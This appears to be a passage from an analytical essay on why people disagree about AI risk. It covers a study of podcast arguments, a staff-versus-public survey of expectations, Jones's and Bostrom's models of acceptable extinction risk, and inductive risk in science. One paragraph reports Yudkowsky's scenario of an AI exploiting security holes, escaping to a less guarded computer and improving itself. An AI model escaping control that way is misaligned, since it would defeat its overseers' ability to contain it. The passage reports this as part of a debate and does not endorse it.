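| Current facts | 38.6% → 19.0% | 33.8% → 7.5% | 34.2% → 6.9% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% → 25.7% | 18.9% → 47.8% | 12.1% → 10.7% |
| Causal claims | 28.6% → 40.1% | 29.0% → 37.8% | 24.0% → 42.3% |
| Definitions | 5.5% → 4.0% | 2.5% → 0.2% | 4.1% → 10.4% |
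| Evaluations | 16.6% → 11.1% | 15.8% → 6.7% | 25.6% → 29.6% |

Optimists and pessimists seldom disagree about current facts. But evidence can also bear on forecasts and causal claims. If "facts" includes these too, disagreements about facts make up about 85% of the root disagreements on extinction, 93% on jobs and 60% on companionship.

Evaluations account for 16% of clashes over extinction but only 11% of the roots. Some people who seem to disagree about values would stop disagreeing if they agreed about what AI will do.

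The debate about AI friends, partners and carers looks different. Evaluations make up 33.4% of the clashes there, about eight points above their base rate. This difference could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from five points below the base rate to 21 points above it, and there were only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions to compare. Values and definitions make up 40% of the roots in this debate, compared with 15% for extinction and 7% for jobs. But causal claims are still the most common root, so Koçak and colleagues go too far when they call the debate "different in kind" and say that it depends on evaluations and definitions.

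The low figures for current facts are also less surprising than they look, because people trying to persuade a listener tend to choose facts the listener will accept. Clashes over facts might therefore fall below their base rate in a debate about almost anything. This habit should affect all three debates, so the differences between them are more informative.

On each topic, optimists and pessimists used a similar mix of evidence and values as premises. Pessimists gave slightly more premises, an average of 5.85 per conclusion versus 5.47 for optimists.

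### Extinction: LeCun and Yampolskiy

LeCun expects engineers to build superintelligence gradually, starting with systems as smart as a cat and adding safeguards as they go. He compares this with the turbojet, which engineers made safe over decades without starting from a general theory of safety. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to modify themselves and some people to want to misuse them. He says that guaranteeing their safety permanently would require writing the most complex software ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more.

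The models found seven clashes between the two arguments, three of them roots:

- a forecast, whether AI will improve slowly enough for safeguards to keep up;
- a causal claim, whether good AIs could stop rogue ones before the damage became permanent;
- a factual claim, whether the history of countermeasures to new technology applies to a disaster that allows no second chance.

The other four clashes, including the one over turbojets, depend on the forecast. Koçak and colleagues conclude that LeCun and Yampolskiy do not differ in values, because both treat extinction as unacceptable.

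The third root of the disagreement is mainly about whether superintelligence is comparable to earlier breakthroughs. Yampolskiy can accept that countermeasures followed every one of those breakthroughs and still deny that they are a guide to superintelligence.

LeCun and Yampolskiy may also disagree about values more than the models' results suggest, because LeCun's conclusion that the risks are manageable assumes that some remaining risk is acceptable. They could agree about how fast AI will improve and still disagree about how much safety is enough.

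Other pairs disagree about what counts as evidence. On the podcast, Andreessen dismissed arguments for extinction as untestable and self-contradictory, while Yudkowsky described in detail how an AI might find security holes, escape to a less guarded computer and improve itself there. The models identified two sources of the dispute: whether such arguments have any testable content and whether the escape story makes sense. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their five kinds of claim don't include a separate one for disputes about what would justify a belief.

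### Jobs: Altman and Dalio

Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expect automation to eliminate jobs, and Dalio also thinks automation is beneficial on average. Altman says the change is no cause for concern, because AI will improve many jobs, create new ones and make everyone much richer. Dalio, however, calls it an emergency that needs a serious plan.

Two of the four root disagreements between Altman and Dalio are causal. Altman expects people to share widely in the gains, while Dalio expects the gains to increase the gap between rich and poor. Altman also expects new jobs to replace the old ones without special help, and Dalio does not. The other two disagreements are evaluative, about whether the change is good on balance and whether something that helps the average person but hurts many others calls for urgent action.

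If economists proved Dalio right about both causal questions, Altman might want a plan too, which would mean their values were never far apart. Or he might say that a much richer society is worth the losses. Nobody can tell from the podcast which he would do, because he assumed there that most people would gain.

This pair is unusual, since evaluations make up only 6.7% of the roots in the jobs debate. The economist Paul Krugman and the investor Kai-Fu Lee are more typical. Krugman argued against a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, by saying that robots are not taking all our jobs. Lee said that software could already replace routine office work, and that job losses would be modest for five years and then grow quickly. The models found one disagreement about the present and one about the future. Krugman said he might reconsider the payment if robots really were taking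 all the jobs, so even his view on policy depended on a fact.

The timing of the interviews makes such comparisons harder. Dalio, Krugman and Lee appeared before the release of ChatGPT, and Altman after it. When the models pair an early guest with a late one, some of the disagreement may come from what happened in between.

### Companionship: Kuyda and Huberman

Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI friend app Replika, argues that young people are lonely despite being constantly online. She says that 80% of conversations with Replika make users feel better immediately and that users begin to feel less lonely. She concludes that AI could relieve loneliness on a scale that nothing else can match, provided companies measure its emotional effects and improve them. Huberman finds AI personas on dating apps concerning because he prefers real human interaction.

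The models classed all the clashes between Kuyda and Huberman as disagreements about values. The clashes stem from two questions, whether talking to an AI can be as valuable as talking to a person and whether its emotional benefits justify using it as a substitute. Koçak and colleagues note that Huberman does not contest Kuyda's measurements. But he was not replying to her. He might have contested them if Fridman had asked, since people can feel better right after a conversation and be just as lonely a year later.

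Kuyda's argument also has a gap that no measurement can close. She defines true connection as being deeply seen and understood, but she claims only that users *feel* seen and understood, which is all her argument needs. Replika can provide connection if that feeling is what matters, but if connection requires someone who actually understands the user, the answer depends on whether there is anyone there to understand. Four of the pessimistic guests argued that AI lacks something a deep relationship needs, such as consciousness or a shared mortality.

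Much of the wider debate about companionship is still about cause and effect. Optimists most often argue that AI companions relieve loneliness in people who lack human company. Pessimists argue that people will come to prefer AIs to human partners, or that companies will exploit users' attachment to AIs to manipulate them. Researchers could test the worry about partners by giving AI companions to a random half of a group of lonely people and checking a year later how much time each half spends with friends.

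Both sides could be right about AI companionship. The same app might comfort an isolated widower and keep a shy teenager from making friends. This helps explain why the models found a contradiction in only 26% of the optimist–pessimist pairs on companionship, compared with 82% on extinction.

In *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) found that 69% of American adults think AI will weaken the bonds between people, including 33% who think it will weaken them a lot. This pessimism is a belief about consequences, so it doesn't show what people would think of AI companions that left human friendships intact.

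Anthropic came closer to asking about values when it surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025. According to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI*, 48% named curing diseases among their three biggest hopes for AI, while the least popular hope was AI as a therapist and a cure for loneliness. People may have passed over it because they don't want comfort from a machine, doubt it would work, or care more about curing diseases. A survey could separate these reasons by asking whether people would welcome an AI companion proven to reduce loneliness.

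### Could the study have missed a conflict of values?

Podcast guests are not typical of the public. Fridman chooses them, and many are scientists or technology executives, who are used to arguing about how things work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes wide gaps between experts and the public over AI's effects on employment, the economy and healthcare. Koçak and colleagues limit their claim to "expert and expert-adjacent speakers", so the unrepresentative sample doesn't undermine it. But values might still divide ordinary people more than they divide these speakers.

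Guests also left many of their values unstated. Koçak and colleagues reply that the models recovered unstated premises, including 42.5% of all the evaluations, so hidden values could still show up as clashes. Dalio, for example, clashes with Altman on two evaluations that Dalio never stated. But a model can fill a gap with the mildest premise that makes the argument work. For an argument about extinction, "extinction is bad" is usually enough. Optimists also accept that premise, so it produces no clash, even if the guest privately holds a much more controversial view about how much risk is tolerable.

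They also reply that the adversarial collaboration, where experts had months to bring out unstated values, traced the disagreement to forecasts and causal beliefs too. This supports the finding about extinction. But the collaboration asked people for probabilities, and two people can give the same probability while caring about very different things, so it would tend to miss the same values.

The percentages also depend on sorting done by language models. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the arguments that the models had extracted and accepted 196 without reservation, but they checked them against the models' own summaries. Nobody reports a similar check of the later steps, which produced the percentages. The evidence that those steps are reliable is that the models agreed with each other. When DeepSeek and Claude found the same clash over extinction, they classified it the same way about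 85% of the time.

If the final label was wrong in the other 15% of cases, and every wrong label hid a clash over values, values would account for about 26% of the roots on extinction, still well behind forecasts and causal claims combined. Random mistakes are therefore unlikely to overturn the result, but the models could share a bias. In one pair, the historian Yuval Noah Harari calls AI systems designed to capture intimacy "psychological and social weapons of mass destruction". The models labelled this a statement of fact, though most readers would also hear a condemnation.

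Another problem is that the models searched for *contradictory* claims, and people often share a value but give it different weight. The two walkers with the umbrella both thought it was bad to get wet, but one of them minded less. If they had explained themselves to Fridman, the models might have found no clash of values, even though this difference in values was all that divided them. Koçak and colleagues do not answer this objection, which applies to all three debates.

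The choice of topics matters too, because a debate about whether AI will kill everyone is bound to contain more forecasts than a debate about what governments should do. The study compared arguments on only three of the 107 topics covered by the guests' conclusions. It left out regulation, for example, which was the subject of 38 optimistic and 65 pessimistic conclusions. Values would not necessarily dominate disagreements about regulation, since Krugman's example shows that people can disagree about policy because of facts. Koçak and colleagues could find out by running the same models on those conclusions. Until someone does, their finding provides little evidence about disagreements over choices such as how much risk is acceptable.

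Finally, values can influence which forecasts people believe, as Kahan's theory of cultural cognition holds. Someone who expects AI to escape control partly because they distrust big companies would give Fridman only the forecast, so the models would record only that. Koçak and colleagues say they study the reasons people express, which may differ from what led those people to their opinions. Their study can therefore show where two arguments differ, but not whether new evidence would change either person's mind.

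### Anthropic's staff and the American public

A survey can compare far more people than a podcast can, and everyone answers the same questions. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) compared what Anthropic's staff and American adults expect from AI. They surveyed 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults in August 2026, according to a Korean summary of their report, Park's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). They asked when AI would match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing a routine email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery.

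The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but they expected very different futures:

| Expectation for 2030 | American public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Average share of my working time that AI could cover | 28% of workers' time | 75% |
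| Economic growth implied by the median person's answers | 5.4% a year | 17.1% a year |

(Sacher and colleagues calculated the growth rates by entering each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model.)

Koçak and colleagues found the same pattern among podcast guests, who broadly agreed about the present but disagreed about the future. Staff and the public even seem to share a causal belief. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues take this to mean that the two groups do not have different theories of the labour market. This is weak evidence, because gloomy people in either group might expect both things without thinking that one causes the other.

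The exact size of the gap is uncertain. The public could answer "don't know", and 12% to 21% did, depending on the question. The analysis leaves these people out, while staff could only skip a question. If the "don't know" answers were counted as not expecting a Nobel-level discovery, the public's 39% would fall to between 31% and 34%. But the original figure rose from 39% to 44% when the survey company repeated the question in September. The public sample also came from an online panel that people choose to join. None of this comes close to explaining a gap of 52 points.

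Anthropic staff may expect more of AI because they have seen it do more. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of staff and 26% of the public said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less. If most Americans had the same experience, they might raise their forecasts. But, as with the experts, staff may have chosen their jobs partly because of their beliefs about AI, and their financial interests may also influence those beliefs.

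These gaps come from questions about what AI will be able to do and how it will affect work, not whether people would welcome the results. To find out whether the two groups also differ in their values, researchers could match employees with members of the public who have the same expectations for 2030 and ask both whether they want that future.

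## Can people agree on the odds and still disagree about going ahead?

Two people who expect exactly the same things from AI can still disagree about whether to build it, because the decision also depends on how much they value each outcome. Their disagreement is subjective in that sense. The economist Charles Jones asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in exchange for much faster economic growth (final version published as *The AI Dilemma* in *American Economic Review: Insights*, 2024). With the facts held fixed, the acceptable risk ranges from 2% to 33%, depending on how much people value becoming richer.

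### When to switch the AI off

In Jones's model, AI makes each person's spending on goods and services, or consumption, grow by 10% a year, compared with the roughly 2% a year by which American living standards have grown for the past 150 years. Each year of using the AI carries a probability δ that it kills everyone. Society chooses how many years to run the AI before switching it off, and if humanity survives, people keep their new standard of living for good.

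After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), where g is the growth rate, and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). Let u(c) be the utility of a year of life with consumption c, and let death count as zero. Society should choose the T that makes this as large as possible:

e^(−δT) × u(c)

Population size and the discounting of future years would multiply the whole expression, so they don't affect the best T.

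An extra year of AI adds about g × c × u′(c) to the survivors' utility, where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. It also brings a probability δ of losing u(c). Society should stop when the gain no longer exceeds the loss, which happens when

v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c))

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States, the life of a 40-year-old is typically valued at about $10 million. Spread over 40 remaining years, that is $250,000 a year. The average person consumes $40,000 a year, so v(c) is about 6 today. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from more money.

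How fast it rises depends on risk aversion, γ, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. Jones's results are:

| γ | Years of AI if δ = 1% | Consumption multiplies by | Total risk of extinction | If δ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
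| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% | Stop at once |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | Stop at once |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | Stop at once |

When δ is 1%, g/δ is 10, so society should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. If we set today's consumption at 1, the value of a year of life for γ = 1 is v(c) = 6 + ln c. It reaches 10 when ln c is 4, which means a 55-fold rise in consumption. That takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. For γ = 2, v(c) = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%.

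When δ is 2% a year, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth 6, so nobody should start. The threshold is 10%/6, or about 1.7% a year, for every γ in the table. People with different γ would therefore agree about whether to start and disagree only about when to stop. Even that disagreement disappears if the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, and nobody can measure the risk precisely enough to tell which it is. Jones says the two figures are "completely made up".

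People with the same γ can also disagree because some are poorer. If γ is 2, a person who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 times their own consumption. With a δ of 2%, that person would want to run the AI for about five years and would accept a total risk of about 10%, while the average American would refuse to start. They differ in exposure, as with Bernoulli's lottery ticket. Jones told the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) that poorer countries might tolerate more risk from AI for this reason (SIEPR, *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, 2024).

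### Is risk aversion a value or a fact about people?

Economists can estimate a person's risk aversion, γ, from choices such as how much insurance they buy. That makes γ look like a measurable trait, and evidence could refute a claim such as "most people's γ is about 2."

But someone still has to decide whose γ should count. Jones suggested to SIEPR that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. If their γ is 1 and everyone else's is 2, we would still have to choose between theirs, the average and that of the most cautious people, however precisely we measured them. People who are willing to risk their own savings might also think this doesn't entitle them to risk everyone's lives.

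Jones prefers a higher γ partly because of what a lower one implies. If γ is 1 or less, unlimited wealth has unlimited utility, so the chance of gaining it would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this "unappealing" and notes that much of the economic literature also uses a γ above 1. We could read his reaction as evidence of people's actual preferences, but it is also a reasonable moral judgement about which bets a society should take.

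### Longer lives

If γ is 2, the utility of a year of life is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's average. Utility is 6 at today's average and can never exceed 7, so even making everyone infinitely rich would improve their lives by only a sixth.

The value of longer lives doesn't have this ceiling, because two good years are worth twice as much as one. Jones's second model includes the possibility that AI lengthens lives. In this model, society decides only once whether to use AI, and all the extinction risk comes at that moment. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table shows the highest risk worth taking for growth of 10% a year, first if AI doesn't change lifespans and then if it doubles them by halving the death rate.

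| γ | Same lifespan | Average lifespan of 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

If γ is 2 and lifespans stay the same, replacing 10% growth with immediate infinite wealth raises the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%. Doubling lifespans raises it to 29%. So people who agree on γ and the danger could still disagree about going ahead because they expect different things from medicine. If Hubinger's lower bound of 10% is about right, a person with a γ of 2 should refuse if AI will only make people richer, but accept if it will also let them live to 200.

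Jones leaves out the option of delaying AI while researchers make it safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, adds it to the model, along with economic growth that doesn't depend on AI. That growth weakens the case for taking large risks, because society gives up less by refusing them.

### Bostrom's risky operation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument relies much more heavily on the prospect of longer lives. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette, as some people do. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die if nothing changes.

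Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view that counts only people who already exist. In his simplest model, they have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence would either kill them all at once or keep their yearly risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

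which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. The result depends on the enormous gain in lifespan. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33%.

In this model, the only choices are to launch now or never. In the later models, society can wait while safety research reduces the risk. Each row of the table below adds an assumption to those in the rows above it, and the entries show the best time to launch.

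| Assumption | 20% risk, falling by a tenth each year | 50% risk, falling by a tenth each year | 50% risk that never falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | After 8 months | After 9.4 years | Now |
| People discount future years at 3% a year | After 2.6 years | After 11.3 years | Never |
| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | Now | After 6.7 years | Now |
| Extra years are worth less to people who already have many | After 1.1 years | After 8.4 years | Now |

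In the top left cell, waiting a year would reduce the risk from 20% to 18%. The chance of surviving the launch would rise from 80% to 82%, an improvement of one part in forty. But one person in forty dies each year in the model, so the gain and the loss nearly cancel out and the best wait is short.

A yearly death rate of one in forty is far too high. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or one person in 130. His model assumes that everyone has the same yearly risk of death, including children and ninety-year-olds. If we put the real death rate into his formula, the best wait in the top left cell is about 11 years instead of eight months. This correction is factual, and in that cell it matters more than any of the values in the table.

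Once developers have a system ready to launch, researchers could study the system itself, so Bostrom expects safety to improve quickly at first and more slowly later. In most of the scenarios he considers, the best plan is to build such a system fast and then pause for a few months or years before launching it, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks it would be better still to base the length of the pause on how the system does in safety tests.

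### Who and what the calculation leaves out

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom ignores future generations, whose importance Bostrom had stressed in much of his earlier work. Bostrom answered similar criticism in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, but thought it might be part of a more plausible view and therefore worth examining separately. Häggström had anticipated this defence in *Full speed ahead!* and found it inadequate, because Bostrom chose to publish this part now and leave the rest for later.

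One reader in the discussion tested how much the omission matters by rerunning the model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. For a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the wait before launch rose from 8 months to 11 years. The risk at launch would then be about 6% instead of 19%, and people alive today could still expect to live about 1,000 more years. So even someone who cares only moderately about the future should reject Bostrom's timetable.

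People alive today want more than long lives for themselves. As Jan Kulveit pointed out in the discussion, they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children is a reason to wait but concern for ageing parents is a reason to hurry, and he expects the two to roughly cancel. He left for future work the wish that the world not end. Häggström thinks most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for the chance to live to 1,000. This is a guess, but a survey could test it.

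Häggström's main demand is for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, since requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban. Bostrom told Kulveit that a patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery, and that analysing the trade-offs can help whoever decides. Bostrom also expects that the actual process won't be the most legitimate one possible. His reply explains why the calculation is useful, but it doesn't answer Häggström's demand for consent. A surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient even when the operation would lengthen the patient's life, and going ahead with AI would expose everyone to the risk, including people who refuse it.

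Critics also doubt that everyone would share in the benefits. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got 1,400 years of life, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours, and the break-even risk would fall from 97% to about 0.001%. Bostrom discusses how the best date differs between young and old or rich and poor, but he leaves out most questions about who would benefit.

Another reader compared two bargains that have the same effect on average life expectancy. In the first, there is a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone gets 1,400 years. In the second, 97% of people are killed for certain and the rest get 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second bargain monstrous, yet anyone who cares about future generations should think the first is even worse, since it will probably leave no survivors to have children. Bostrom replied that the simple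 model shows only when life expectancy rises, and that he never meant it to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that killing people may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. Jones's models also treat a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population, though Jones acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse.

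The surgery comparison also assumes that no other treatment will come along. Some readers thought that ordinary medical research, or specialised AI well short of superintelligence, might extend lives with much less danger. Bostrom agreed that progress on ageing would be a good reason to wait longer, but said it had been slow so far. His paper includes scenarios in which death rates fall sharply before the launch. In one, with a starting risk of 50%, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, so we can't tell how much weight these scenarios deserve.

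### Which way each value pushes

| Value choice | Reasons to go ahead sooner | Reasons to wait or refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Whose lives count | Only people alive today matter | Later generations matter too |
| Discounting | People are impatient for a much better life | Extra centuries of life are too distant to count for much |
| Risk aversion | Great wealth or a very long life is worth a gamble | Extra wealth and years lose value quickly |
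| Fairness | The old, sick and poor come first, and they have least to lose | The young should have the chance of a full life, and everyone should share the gains |
| Consent | Good expected results are enough | Most people must agree first |

The effect of discounting is the hardest of these to predict. In Bostrom's simplest model, a discount rate of 3% a year lowers the break-even risk from 97% to 44%, because most of the 1,400 years are far away. But if life after the launch would be much better than life now, discounting can also favor launching sooner, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon.

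Caring more about the distant future doesn't always favour caution either. In Jones's second model, with a γ of 2 and infinite wealth, discounting the future less reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same. But if AI doubles lifespans, discounting less raises the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%, because later generations would live longer too. The 91.2% figure comes partly from assuming a constant birth rate, which makes the population grow faster forever when people live longer. In a simpler example with no discounting and a fixed number of births each year, Jones finds that doubling lifespans still justifies a risk of up to 50%.

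Concerns about fairness can also support either an earlier or a later launch. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier one, since people who are old or seriously ill can't wait for a safer one. Someone who thinks that about seventy years make a full life would instead protect the young, who haven't had theirs yet. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their time, but it doesn't show that a person's thousandth year matters as much as a child's tenth.

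### Agreeing on action without agreeing on the odds

People who disagree widely about the odds can still want the same policy. One sceptic in the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues thought policy should be the same whether the risk was 1% or 25%.

People who disagree about the odds could plausibly still agree on some spending on safety. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US GDP per person. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that if the danger is spread over two decades, this could justify spending 5% of GDP a year on reducing it, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the scenarios he considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even if future generations are given no weight. Someone who puts the risk at 25% might want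 to spend more than someone who puts it at 1%, but both would support spending at least 1% of GDP.

People with different values can agree on such a policy too. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. People who give great weight to future generations would go further and accept extreme sacrifices by people alive today, which Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government cannot impose. Both groups can still campaign together for more spending until it reaches the level that cost-benefit analysis supports.

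The sceptic's remark is less convincing when the choice is whether to launch a superintelligence. If γ is 2 and AI would only make people richer, Jones's limit is 4.9%, so society should go ahead if the risk of extinction is 1% and refuse if it is 25%. If AI would also double lifespans, the limit is 29%, and society should go ahead in both cases. Someone who won't accept even a 0.5% risk should refuse in both. Two people could each say what risk they would accept before spending eight weeks arguing about whether it is 1% or 25%, since their answers may show that they already agree about what to do.

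## Do value judgements enter the risk estimate itself?

Jones and Bostrom take the probability of disaster as given, then use values to decide whether the gamble is worth taking. Some philosophers of science doubt that anyone can keep estimating a risk separate from making value judgements, because scientists already rely on values when they decide what to report as true. If so, a risk estimate can be subjective, in the sense of depending on values, before anyone asks what to do about the risk.

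### How sure is sure enough?

No amount of evidence makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide when they have enough. The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. Before we accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison, we want to be very sure, because a mistake could kill people. We would accept weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. How bad a mistake would be is an ethical question, so Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgements when they accept or reject a hypothesis, and not only when they choose what to study. Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

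Rudner asked how confident the Manhattan Project physicists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had not required more confidence. An AI company that calls a new model safe to release has also decided how much confidence is enough, even if nobody there said so explicitly.

The argument works if scientists accept and reject hypotheses. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Richard Jeffrey (1956) replied that they shouldn't. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor wants to give the vaccine to children and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The evidence may be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so a scientist who just declares the batch clean or not clean will fail one of them. Always using the strictest standard doesn't help, because the vet would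 then throw away vaccine that was good enough for the monkeys. Jeffrey thought the scientist should report a probability and let the doctor and the vet each apply their own values to it.

Experts who give a p(doom) are following this advice. People with different values can all use a probability such as "more than 10%." Someone who says "AI is an existential threat" has accepted a claim without saying how sure they wanted to be before accepting it.

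Jeffrey admitted that real science differs from his proposal. Physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws, without attaching a probability to them. His proposal also needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, and the dispute over reference classes shows that experts on AI are far from having one.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 10%, and so must have decided that the evidence for that hypothesis was strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious to his view.

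Rudner's objection seems wrong about credences but right about published figures. A person can be 10% confident of something without first concluding anything about their own confidence, just as they can be hungry without first concluding that they are hungry. But publishing a figure has consequences, and an expert has to decide whether to work on it for another month, whether to give a range, and whether to round 7% up to 10% or down to 5%. If too low a figure could lead to deaths and too high a figure would only cost money, the expert has a moral reason to round up.

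Scientific advisers have less room to avoid such choices than other scientists. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Katie Steele defends a version of Rudner's conclusion for advisers, partly by distinguishing private from public decisions. An expert's private credence can be as vague as the evidence, but if a minister wants to hear "low", "medium" or "high", an expert who hesitates between two of these has to choose which mistake to risk.

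### When to treat a danger as real

Jeffrey used small tables of outcomes to get from a probability to a decision, and the same method gives a general rule for responding to dangers. Let p be the probability that a danger is real. Someone who takes precautions against an unreal danger has raised a false alarm, which costs C(false alarm). Someone who ignores a real danger has made a miss. C(miss) is how much worse this turns out than taking precautions would have. The expected loss from acting is (1 − p) × C(false alarm), and the expected loss from not acting is p × C(miss). Acting is better when

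p × C(miss) > (1 − p) × C(false alarm)

which we can rearrange as

p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%.

| How bad a miss is, compared with a false alarm | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|
| A third as bad | 75% |
| Equally bad | 50% |
| 9 times as bad | 10% |
| 99 times as bad | 1% |
| 999 times as bad | 0.1% |

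In one of Jeffrey's examples, a skater thinks the ice on a lake is four times as likely to hold as to break, which puts the chance of a soaking at 20%. If a soaking is as bad as an afternoon's skating is good, the threshold is 50% and the skater should go. If it is more than four times as bad, the threshold falls below 20% and the skater should stay on the bank, even though the chance of a soaking is still 20%.

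By this rule, people can agree on p but disagree about whether AI is "a real danger", or agree that it is despite very different estimates of p. Someone who puts p at 20%, the concerned group's median in the 2023 forecasting study, should act if a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. Someone at the sceptics' median of 0.12% should act if it is more than about 830 times as bad. Judging these costs is partly a factual matter, because C(miss) counts only the harm that precautions would have avoided. Many people would say that extinction is more than 830 times as bad as a year's delay to AI, but to justify the delay at 0.12% they would also need to believe that it would prevent extinction.

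The rule also reveals a mistake that cautious people easily make. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.5%, and a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold for taking precautions is then 1%, so they aren't justified. But if an expert reports 2% "to be on the safe side", everyone who uses the rule will take them. The expert has counted the badness of a miss twice, once in the probability and again in the threshold. This is a good argument for Jeffrey's division of labour, which some institutions imitate by separating the people who assess a risk from those who decide what to do about it.

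### Choices inside a study

Researchers make many choices before they can report a probability. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Heather Douglas (2000) argued that values properly enter into these choices too. Her examples come from research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer in rats.

Researchers must first choose a level of statistical significance. At the usual 5% level, a harmless chemical would look harmful in about one test in twenty. A stricter level produces fewer false alarms but more misses. Only a better study reduces both, and Douglas cites a cost of about $3 million for a two-year study of 200 rats. A false alarm leads governments to regulate a chemical too strictly, which costs industry money, while a miss leaves people exposed to a poison. The right balance depends on how one weighs those harms.

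The evidence can also be ambiguous. In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a dioxin study that became central to regulation. Pathologists have examined its slides of female rats' livers at least three times, for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and at the paper industry's request in 1990, and counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven pathologists in 1990 could not agree on how to classify some growths, so they took a majority vote. Calling every borderline growth harmless makes dioxin look safer than calling them all cancers. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have solved this, because livers from the two higher doses showed visible signs of poisoning.

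Finally, researchers have to interpret the results. Rats on the lowest dose did not have significantly more tumours than rats given no dioxin. That dose may be safe, or groups of 50 rats may be too small to detect a rise of one percentage point, which would matter a great deal in a population of millions. Countries that assumed a safe dose exists set their limits about 100 times higher than those that did not, such as the United States.

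The same problem affects the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which found no significant benefit to novices from AI. The usual significance level guards against reporting a false benefit but protects much less against missing a real one. Someone who thinks missing a real benefit would be far worse should ask how large a benefit the results don't rule out.

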